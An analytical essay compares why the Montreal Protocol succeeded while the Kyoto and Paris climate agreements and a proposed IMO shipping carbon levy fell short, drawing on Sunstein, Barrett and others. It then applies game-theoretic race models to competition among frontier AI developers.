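Governments came close to agreeing on a worldwide carbon charge for international shipping, whose emissions Kyoto's targets had left out. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft by 63 votes to 16. The charge would have covered ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnes regardless of flag, so owners could not have avoided it by registering their ships in another country.

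The plan set two limits on emissions per unit of energy, both of which would tighten over time. In the first years, a ship's owner would pay $380 for each tonne above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two. Owners of ships that emitted less than the stricter limit allowed would earn credits they could sell. The payments would go into a fund to reward clean fuels and help developing countries, which partly answered the objection about fairness.

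The members met in October 2025 to adopt the plan. The Trump administration threatened governments that supported it with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia proposed delaying the decision for a year, and the members agreed by 57 votes to 49. China, which had supported the draft in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

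Some governments had economic reasons to want a delay, so the American threats may not have decided the vote. But the threats show a limit of Nordhaus's model, which assumes that nobody retaliates. His tariff makes it expensive to stay outside an agreement, and a country with a large enough market can use the same method to make it expensive to join. Defenders of clubs reply that a large coalition could withstand such pressure, because retaliating against many trading partners at once is costly. No such coalition had formed by October 2025. Governments risked immediate American penalties for voting for the shipping charge and none from the other side for voting to delay it.

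## Why the ozone treaty succeeded and the climate treaties fell short

The members of the Montreal Protocol have almost eliminated the chemicals they first agreed to control, while the world's greenhouse gas emissions have kept growing under Kyoto and Paris. Some scholars think ozone was the easier problem, because the solution was cheap and the rich countries that paid for it were protecting themselves. Others credit the treaty's rules. The disagreement matters in practice because negotiators can copy a treaty's rules but not the circumstances that favoured it.

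### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein argues that American decisions largely determined what happened to the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, and that a rough sense of domestic costs and benefits drove those decisions. His ozone figures are EPA estimates from the time of the negotiations. For Kyoto he relied on work by Joseph Boyer and Nordhaus, the economist who later proposed climate clubs.

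| United States, billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with the treaty in force | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal limits, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with the treaty in force | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Under Montreal, Americans could expect about $170 in benefits for every dollar they spent, while under Kyoto they would spend $27 for every dollar of benefit. The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the contrast is too large for inflation to matter.

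The ozone treaty's benefits came from better health. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of them. Cataract cases would fall from over 25 million to two million. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because, as Nordhaus and Boyer calculated, the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They also expected moderate warming to do less damage in the United States than in most other places.

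Kyoto's cost depended on how freely countries could trade emissions. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the United States would pay $852 billion without effective trading and $91 billion with worldwide trading. They thought $325 billion was most likely, with trading only among industrialized countries. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the expected benefit. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration predicted that the average family's energy bills would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the loss at $2,700 per household. Sunstein thinks the industry figure was badly inflated, but it was widely publicized, and his argument is about what politicians believed.

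The ozone estimates are less reliable than they look. Sunstein also reports a separate estimate for the whole world of about $1,131 billion in benefits between 1987 and 2060, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. The EPA looked a century further ahead and counted far more deaths. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, the benefits to the United States would still have exceeded the costs.

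Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. In the example of a hundred states, each state that acted gave up 10 units and gained only 1 itself, so it did better by doing nothing. For the United States, the benefit of its own CFC cuts was about 65 times the cost, so it gained by acting whatever others did and had no reason to cheat once it had joined. Kyoto didn't solve a prisoner's dilemma for the United States either. A treaty does that only if each party gains when everyone complies, and on these figures the United States would have lost $313 billion. Sunstein thinks that climate change itself may well be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a better treaty that included developing countries would benefit the world.

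The EPA's projections largely explain why an ozone treaty was needed even if the United States gained by acting alone. Without controls, the ozone layer would lose 15.7 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2100. If only the United States acted, the losses would be 10.4 percent and 49 percent. American restraint would therefore have provided partial protection for several decades, after which growing use elsewhere would have cancelled it.

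Other governments also had less to gain. European negotiators wanted only a freeze. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had a weaker reason to act, and Sunstein thinks they needed payment. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, argues that the rich countries that released most of the CFCs were mostly harming themselves, because they were at high latitudes, closest to the ozone losses at the poles. They needed the treaty to stop low-latitude countries from taking up production, and they gained enough from it to pay those countries not to. But the countries that will probably suffer most from climate change are poor and can't afford to pay the large emitters to stop.

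Self-interest also helps explain why the United States and Britain switched sides between the two issues. The Americans had already given up most CFC sprays and wanted other countries to do the same, while Britain, a large exporter of CFCs, resisted. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". In the climate negotiations, Britain was among the keenest supporters of limits and the United States was the main obstacle. By 1997 British emissions were already 5 percent below their 1990 level, and German emissions were 10 percent below it because East German industry had collapsed. Britain and Germany had made much of their reductions before they promised anything, whereas the United States faced the most expensive cuts.

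This reversal counts against some simpler explanations. If Europeans simply cared more about the environment than Americans, they would probably have led on ozone too. Party politics doesn't explain it well either, since Ronald Reagan ratified the Montreal Protocol and Bill Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate. But Sunstein includes public opinion and business lobbying among the causes, which makes his account more realistic but also harder to refute, because almost any government decision will suit somebody powerful at home.

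Japan bought or earned nearly 400 million emissions units from abroad to meet its Kyoto target, although no one could have forced it to comply. This is hard to explain with a narrow version of the theory.

### Objections to the cost-benefit account

In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Orszag and Dinan, two officials at the US Congressional Budget Office, accepted that perceived costs and benefits influence governments but disputed what follows from this. They used figures from Sunstein's own article to set out the expected damage from 2.5°C of warming.

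| Country or region | Expected damage, % of GDP | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4.93 | $820 |
| European Union | 2.83 | $34,149 |
| United States | 0.45 | $44,970 |
| China | 0.22 | $2,010 |
| Russia | −0.65 (a gain) | $5,780 |

The European figures cover slightly different groups of countries, but they help to explain why Europe was keener than the United States. India's policy is harder to predict from damage alone, because the country had the most to lose and still refused a target. Its refusal makes more sense given how poor it was.

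Sunstein suggested that worldwide emissions trading could make a treaty more attractive to the Americans by bringing China in. Orszag and Dinan replied that trading would lower the total cost but do little to change who benefits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Trading could even leave the United States worse off. If China received enough allowances to cover its expected growth, other countries would have to accept fewer. The United States would then buy allowances from China, transferring income to a country it regarded as an industrial competitor.

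Orszag and Dinan's other criticism is more damaging to the Kyoto figures. Nordhaus and Boyer treated catastrophic warming as a chance of losing a quarter of the world's income, then averaged that chance into a much smaller, certain loss. Orszag and Dinan compare emissions cuts to insurance, which people buy to avoid ruin even when the average loss is small. A catastrophe elsewhere would also spill over into the United States. On this view, American benefits could be much larger than $12 billion, though nobody knows by how much. The criticism bears more on whether the United States was right to refuse Kyoto than on why it refused, since the low estimates were the influential ones at the time.

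In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US government official from 1992 to 2001, argues that cost-benefit estimates for Kyoto are so speculative as to be meaningless. They put no sensible price on lost cultures or human rights, and their results depend heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which analysts reduce the value of future harms. They also cover Kyoto alone, although governments intended it as the first of several steps. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's value lay in the later agreements it might make possible.

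That last objection is a good one. If Kyoto had led China to accept a limit ten years later, most of the treaty's benefits would have come from Chinese cuts that don't appear in the table. But an American senator in 1997 could reasonably have doubted that China would accept one.

Magraw says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy. Agencies had different legal duties and used such analysis differently. He blames an anti-regulatory Congress, George W. Bush's ties to the oil industry, his administration's hostility to international law, and a Senate that had become reluctant to approve any environmental treaty. When a member of his staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw also points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself.

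Magraw saw the process from inside, which gives his account some weight. But most of his explanations concern the Bush years, and Democrats had already joined Republicans in a 95–0 Senate vote against a treaty like Kyoto when Clinton was president. A widespread belief that such a treaty would be expensive and would exempt China explains that vote better than hostility to environmental rules does. Sunstein's argument requires only that rough belief, and he says explicitly that officials did not have to know the numbers.

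Grundmann, who studies science and technology policy, says in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) that cost-benefit analysis did not play a decisive role in the Montreal Protocol and that the treaty came about despite long resistance from the White House. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN. He also points to political accidents. American manufacturers already faced CFC rules at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too. The European Community stopped resisting after the Green Party entered the German parliament, and Britain was outmanoeuvred.

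For the American story he relies on the history by Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. But Sunstein quotes the same book, in which Benedick calls the study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the argument within the administration. The two readings are compatible, because the coalition had spent years getting strict controls onto the agenda before the study arrived and helped settle the dispute in the coalition's favour. The study probably couldn't have done so if the costs had looked like Kyoto's.

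### Making it expensive to stay out

American self-interest can't explain why every other government eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, including many with little to fear from ozone loss. The best-known answer comes from the economist Scott Barrett, who also ran the poker-chip experiments with Dannenberg. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett assumes that states usually care only about their own interests, so to succeed, a treaty has to change what it is in their interest to do. He thinks most environmental treaties fail at this and counts the Montreal Protocol among the few that succeed.

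In the economic theory of self-enforcing agreements, members can reward a state that joins by cutting their own emissions more, and punish one that leaves by cutting them less. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, points out that members also harm themselves when they punish a state this way.

In the example of a hundred states, the stable number of members is eleven. Each pays 10 and receives 11, for a gain of 1. If one left, the other ten would only break even by continuing, so they might as well stop. The state that left would then lose its gain of 1, so it stays. With twelve members, any one of them would do better to leave, because the other eleven would still gain by continuing and the state that left would get 11 instead of 2. The eleven-member treaty produces total gains of 990 units, of which 979 go to the 89 outsiders.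 If all hundred states took part, the total would be 9,000.

A trade restriction can change this. Suppose each state outside the treaty loses 0.2 units in trade for every member, while members lose no trade. A state still loses 9 units on balance by joining, but with 45 other members, it also loses 9 units (45 × 0.2) by staying out.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
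|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 20 | 11 | 16 |
| 45 | 36 | 36 |
| 60 | 51 | 48 |
| 99 | 90 | 79.2 |

With fewer than 45 members, states prefer to stay out and the treaty unravels. Above that number, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so the treaty grows until everyone is in. Barrett calls such agreements tipping treaties. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the same conclusion more generally. Linking trade to a public good at best produces a coordination game, in which states still have to get past the tipping point together. This is a reason to delay a treaty's obligations until enough governments have ratified, as the Montreal Protocol did.

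The example generously assumes that members lose nothing by restricting trade, when both sides usually gain from trade. If each member also lost 0.2 for every state still outside, a state deciding whether to join would weigh the loss of trade with outsiders if it joined against the loss of trade with members if it didn't. It would break even only if 72 others had already joined. Members would also be tempted not to carry out their threat to restrict trade, since doing so would hurt them too.

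This is why Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, puts so much weight on whether a threat is credible. He gives an example from trade law. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in a presidential election less than a year away. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

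The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying CFCs from non-members, production would have moved to those countries, and members' own factories would have lost sales without much benefit to the ozone layer. Stopping the imports would have prevented both. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. Members dropped the idea of also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them after experts advised that such a ban was impractical.

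With carbon, nearly all goods fall into this impracticable category. Two identical steel bars from the same country can have very different emissions, depending on where each mill gets its electricity. Governments can try to calculate the difference, as Europe does with its border levy, or put a blunt tariff on all goods. Barrett doubts that a blunt tariff would work well. It would have to be severe to change behaviour, but threats become less credible as they become more severe, and countries that considered the treaty unfair might retaliate. The later American threats over the shipping charge are some evidence for his view.

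The cost of cutting emissions makes this worse. If restraint in the hundred-state example cost 30 units instead of 10, a state would lose 29 by joining. Even if all 99 other states had joined, the same trade restriction would cost an outsider only 19.8, so there would be no tipping point unless the members imposed a harsher penalty.

Barrett thinks an effective treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply, and require them to do something substantial. Governments can easily manage one or two of these by giving up the third. Almost every country joined the UN climate convention of 1992 and none has violated it, but it doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. When the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded more credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying, so the treaty kept its members by requiring less of them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate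 Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports on an experimental game from which Barrett concluded that the Paris Agreement, like its predecessors, gives governments no assurance that others will act.

Barrett doubted that Kyoto's members would suspend an important seller from the carbon market, because this would raise prices for buyers. They did suspend Ukraine in 2011, but by then the market had such a glut of allowances that buyers hardly needed Ukrainian ones.

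Whether the trade restrictions brought countries into the Montreal Protocol is difficult to test, because a threat goes unused both when it works perfectly and when nobody needed it. Developing countries also received money and ten extra years to comply, which Barrett lists among the reasons for the treaty's success. He concedes that ozone started with unusually favourable conditions, but adds that protecting it looks easy only in hindsight. The strongest evidence for his theory is indirect. Countries with little to gain from the ozone layer joined a treaty that required them to give up useful chemicals, but they did not do the same for the climate. This supports an explanation that combines penalties and payments, but does not show how much each contributed.

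### Did the substitutes come before the rules?

Protecting the ozone layer was cheap because industry replaced CFCs faster and at lower cost than expected. If the replacements already existed in 1987, the treaty may have done little more than confirm a change under way. If companies developed them because of the treaty, governments might be able to prompt companies to develop substitutes for other harmful products by restricting those products first.

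Legal Planet argues that the few firms that made CFCs already had substitutes available or "in the pipeline" before the treaty. Some European officials suspected at the time that the Reagan administration favoured strict controls because American producers had secretly developed substitutes. Sunstein, drawing on Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, also links industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes.

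But the search for substitutes began under pressure. Sunstein, again citing Parson, says the major American producers started looking for them when they faced public concern and regulation in the 1970s. European producers, under much less pressure, tried to keep their existing markets for as long as possible. Producers in both places knew how to make chemicals, so regulation plausibly explains the difference. DuPont also became more enthusiastic about developing substitutes once it expected an international market for them. It could invest in a more expensive refrigerant with some confidence only if its competitors couldn't keep selling the cheap one.

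The answer probably varies by product. Alternatives to CFC spray cans were cheap and available before the American ban, so consumers could switch quickly. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and other uses took longer. In 1986 DuPont had made progress in the laboratory but was still some way from selling a product. The 1987 limits gave firms a reason to finish the work, and the resulting substitutes then made stricter limits acceptable. Sunstein suggests that public relations, the low profits on CFCs and the prospect of beating foreign competitors may also have influenced DuPont.

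CFC producers could also switch to selling replacements more easily than fossil fuel companies can. Barrett notes that they were the companies best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty opened a new market to them as it closed the old one. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and still keep its customers. A coal company's mines and knowledge of mining are of little use in making solar panels. Legal Planet adds that CFC producers were diversified chemical firms, whereas many large energy companies depend almost entirely on fossil fuels. This helps to explain why the energy industry fought climate policy much harder and for much longer than CFC producers fought the ozone treaty.

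Kyoto's negotiators had no comparable alternative to fossil fuels in 1997. By 2015 solar power was starting to become one, but German subsidies and Chinese factories had done more than Kyoto's targets to make solar panels cheap. Solar power is therefore evidence that governments can create substitutes, but only weak evidence that treaty limits will do so.

### A few factories, or the whole economy

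In 1987 the Montreal Protocol covered eight chemicals, which a small number of firms made for a limited range of uses. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks, ships and home heating, and almost everyone has a stake in at least one. Magraw thinks Sunstein underestimates this difference. Regulating more activities involves more ministries and lobbies and requires agreement on more measures, which can paralyse a government even when the total benefits exceed the costs.

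*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* argues that several features made the ozone problem much easier to solve, despite the many actors spread across the world and harm that lay in the future. The risk of skin cancer was easy to explain, the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, there were reasonable substitutes, and the scientific consensus was strong.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientific agreement was complete. Aircraft were still measuring ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic at the time, according to an International Science Council post for the treaty's 35th anniversary. A NASA panel confirmed a global decline in ozone the following year. Scientific agreement may, however, explain why members tightened the limits so quickly.

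Barrett concludes from Montreal's narrow scope that countries should break the climate problem into separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with the means of enforcement that suits it. Kyoto set a combined target for six kinds of gas so that countries could cut whichever was cheapest. Economists admired this design, but it meant that enforcement could be no stronger than it was for the hardest gas to control. Project Syndicate's author page *Scott Barrett* lists a January 2024 commentary in which he and others again called for narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model.

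HFCs, a group of industrial gases, provide a partial test of whether the type of harm explains the treaties' different results. If it did, governments would have treated HFCs like carbon dioxide, because they harm the climate but not the ozone layer. Yet under the Kigali Amendment governments agreed to limit HFCs everywhere, including in China and India, and the United States ratified it. A country that expected little damage from warming had no more reason to worry about warming from HFCs than from coal. The cost of cutting emissions must therefore have mattered a great deal, along with the existence of a treaty that already covered the same companies and paid poor countries' expenses.

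In his 2008 article, Barrett cites an estimate that it would have cost governments less than €100 million to eliminate the HFC-23 emissions then earning Kyoto credits, about €4.6 billion less than buying the credits. He also cites research that the Montreal Protocol had by then cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, although protecting the climate wasn't its purpose.

This comparison is better than most because both cases involve the same harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. HFCs have few producers, available substitutes and a treaty with trade restrictions, so all the favourable conditions were again present together.

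Narrow agreements also have a limit. Governments can regulate refrigerants separately from the rest of the economy without much trouble, but electricity would be harder to separate because steelmakers, carmakers and households all depend on it. A treaty that covered only what was easy to separate would leave out most carbon dioxide emissions.

### Learning what could be replaced

None of these explanations accounts very well for how far the Montreal Protocol went after 1987. The EPA's estimate was for a 50 percent cut, but within five years members had agreed to eliminate CFCs. In their book *Fixing the Climate*, which the International Science Council summarizes, the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor argue that the treaty succeeded because it organized experiments.

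On their account, governments began with a "thin" consensus. They agreed that CFCs were dangerous enough to act on, but not on how large the risk was or how industry would manage without them. The treaty gave few details about solutions, so chemical companies and local regulators had to work them out where people used the chemicals. Members revised the schedule as they learned what was possible. The rules for countries that fell behind were lenient at first, which let those countries admit problems and fix them. But firms knew that the limits were likely to tighten and that penalties could follow, so waiting was risky.

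In 1987, governments could not have known what it would cost to do without CFCs entirely, because nobody had tried. Through a process that a table of costs does not show, the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, adjustable limits and exemptions let members find out industry by industry, and each industry's progress made the next limit easier to assess.

Kyoto had nothing like this. Its targets covered a country's whole economy for five years, so missing one revealed little about whether the problem lay in power stations or lorries. Governments could also comply by buying cheap allowances from abroad, without learning how to cut their own emissions. Paris comes closer by asking for new pledges every five years, but these still mostly concern national totals, and a government can report failure without anyone having to find a solution.

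Victor, quoted by the International Science Council, complains that people have "learned the wrong lessons" from Montreal by neglecting this experimental side. He and Sabel expect climate diplomacy mostly to follow and support practical problem-solving, a pattern that solar power fits rather well.

The account is hard to test, however, because any treaty's success can be credited to learning and any failure blamed on a lack of it. A fair test would need a treaty that had good arrangements for learning and dealt with a problem as expensive to solve as carbon emissions. It would also be wrong to treat learning as an alternative to penalties, because the companies experimented under a deadline. Without some reason to expect stricter rules, a profitable firm might have chosen not to find out whether it could do without CFCs.

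### Comparing the three treaties

The explanations are easier to reconcile if they apply to different stages. Self-interest best explains why the United States pushed for strict limits. Trade restrictions and payments help explain why so many other countries accepted them, and learning helps explain why members went so much further than they first promised. Cheap substitutes and a small industry made each of these steps easier. The table shows these factors for each of the three treaties.

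| Factor | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result for the US if it met the limits alone | Gain of $1,352 billion | Loss of $325 billion | Depends on the pledge it chooses |
| Limits for developing countries | Yes, ten years later | None | Each country sets its own |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in listed goods | None | None |
| Money for developing countries | Extra costs of complying | Sale of project credits | General climate finance |
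| Substitutes at the time | Ready for sprays, in development for other uses | Few at a competitive price | Solar and wind power becoming cheap |
| Coverage in the original text | Eight chemicals | Six kinds of gas, most of the economy | Potentially all emissions |
| How limits change | Members vote, with expert advice | Each country must consent | Each country submits a new pledge |
| Result | Almost all the listed chemicals gone | Members complied, world emissions rose | About 2.8°C of warming under current policies |

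Almost every factor favours Montreal, so comparing the three treaties can't isolate the effect of any one of the seven possible causes. Sunstein, who compared only two treaties, warned against drawing general conclusions from them. The treaties also aren't independent, since Kyoto's negotiators copied Montreal's timetable of targets and the Paris negotiators were reacting to Kyoto.

Even a few cases can show that a condition doesn't always guarantee a treaty's success or isn't always necessary. Legally binding targets and nearly universal membership are not enough, because Kyoto had the first, Paris has had the second, and both fell short. A treaty can start without complete scientific certainty or a president known for protecting the environment.

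The comparison is much weaker evidence of how far good rules can make up for bad circumstances, which is the question that matters most to anyone designing another treaty. Montreal had much stronger rules than Kyoto and Paris, but it also dealt with a much cheaper problem. Governments have never tried Montreal's penalties on a problem as expensive as carbon dioxide, so Barrett's theory remains untested where it would be most useful. They have also never tried to phase out CFCs without those penalties, and American pressure, cheap substitutes and a fund for poor countries might have been enough.

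## Whether competition among AI developers is the same kind of problem

Billions of people burn fuel, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers fear, any one of the leading developers could cause a catastrophe on its own. AI development is therefore a poor match for Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, which involves a great many actors.

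Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability involves only a few powerful actors, so it fits the number of AI developers better. It doesn't fit their intent, because a government that launches a nuclear first strike means to destroy its enemy, while AI companies want to sell a product. Bostrom covers this kind of case with a variation on the Manhattan Project. Suppose its physicists had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and had needed ten more years to find out for certain. They would have wanted everybody to wait. But they would have feared that a 1 percent risk would not stop Hitler, and they might have tested the bomb so that he would not be the only one with it.

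Bostrom classes this as Type-2a even though nobody intends the destruction. The harm is a risk externality, a chance of harm that one actor's choice imposes on others who have no part in the decision. AI development fits this description if developers are racing, cutting safety effort or moving faster than they would otherwise choose because they fear a rival will get ahead.

Developers might instead go ahead even if they could coordinate perfectly, because they think the benefits outweigh the risk. If they were wrong, Bostrom would call it a Type-0 vulnerability, an accident caused by bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. An agreement to slow down together would not help in that case, because no developer would want one. But at least two heads of AI companies say they would want one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis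 Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Such statements are easy to make, so they are only weak evidence of what either company would do.

### A model with two teams

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so they reduce its score:

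**score = c − s**

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting corners when µ is small.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

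In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both start at the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5. Above that level each team benefits from cutting safety, and below it from adding safety, so both settle at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

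Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time and could have expected 0.5. Like the hundred states, they end up worse off because each could gain by abandoning the better outcome.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(e × n), capped at 1. The table applies this and the model's other formulas to a few cases.

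| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by skimping on them. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

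Knowledge about capabilities increases the danger because teams can then tell when they have a reason to gamble. In the table's second row, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions. If each learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number, so a weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses only 0.2. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3. A close race is therefore very dangerous even if both teams are highly capable.

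Taken literally, this is an argument for secrecy, but the teams in the model choose only once and can't make agreements or respond to a rival's moves. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could get in the way of building trust. They also assume that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so their percentages are not forecasts.

### When rivals can respond to each other

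Openness is mostly beneficial in later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes work in which publishing capabilities reduces the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. It also describes a model in which a developer with a comfortable lead shares some of its technology with the laggard, which leaves the race in return.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh go further by letting firms watch each other and react. Two firms develop their technology until they decide to stop, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 percent. If the month carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 3 percent, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too, which turns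 the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit. But if firms take long enough to find out, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. Each firm also has to believe that its rival is rational enough to stop. When that trust is moderate, faster detection can make matters worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

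In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as AI capabilities do not get ahead of safety research. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 5 percent a year with no danger. Racing is then worse for both firms once it carries a risk equivalent to a 5 percent chance of disaster every year.

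That does not guarantee they will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, both are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

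Both models assume that the firms know and agree on how large the risk is. Real developers do not know this, and in the experiments with poker chips, groups stopped cooperating when they did not know where the danger began. So although the models show that competitors could restrain themselves without a government, they probably make restraint look easier than it is.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

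Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not frighten every developer into caution. If one side's AI destroys the world, the other side suffers just as much as if it had built the AI itself. The disaster therefore cancels out when a developer compares racing with waiting, and the choice depends only on the prize.

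Whether a company should race can depend on whether racing raises the risk of disaster. Suppose its rival will deploy an AI whatever the company does, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If disaster is avoided, racing gives the company an even chance of a prize worth 1, and waiting gives it nothing. If the risk is 20 percent either way, racing is worth 0.4 (half of 80 percent) more than waiting, however bad the disaster would be. Now suppose racing raises the risk to 30 percent, perhaps because both companies hurry. The chance of the prize is then worth only 0.35, and racing adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster. The company should wait if it thinks the disaster would be more than 3.5 times as bad as the prize is good.

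Tan's conclusion therefore holds only if a developer can't reduce the danger by waiting. That might be true of a small company far behind a reckless leader. It is much less plausible for one of two front-runners, since the worry about racing is that each makes the other hurry. Tan contrasts his result, which assumes the rival is already racing, with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

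In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the answer depends on what governments believe. Two states each choose between pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field, and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe sufficiently worse than losing the race, both pause. If they have a greater fear of losing and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases is a range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, because the state behind can win only by cutting corners.

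This approach is more useful than asking whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because a change in beliefs can turn one game into another. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a stable pause now, but that the room is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence they cite for changing beliefs is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show what a president would do in a close race.

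### The shared risk and the prize

Competing AI developers, like polluters, bear only part of the harm they may cause, but they also have a further reason to hurry because each wants to be first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two incentives.

In his model, labs divide their compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems, between serving customers, safety research and making their models more capable. A lab that slows down gives safety research more time. Gan calculates how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the total risk before a lab would accept it:

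**required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

N is the number of labs, and r is the loss from waiting a month, which he sets at 0.25 percent. κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first part comes to 0.75 percent and the second to 7.5 percent. If a rule bound all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile at just 0.25 percent, because the whole risk would count and the labs' relative positions would stay the same.

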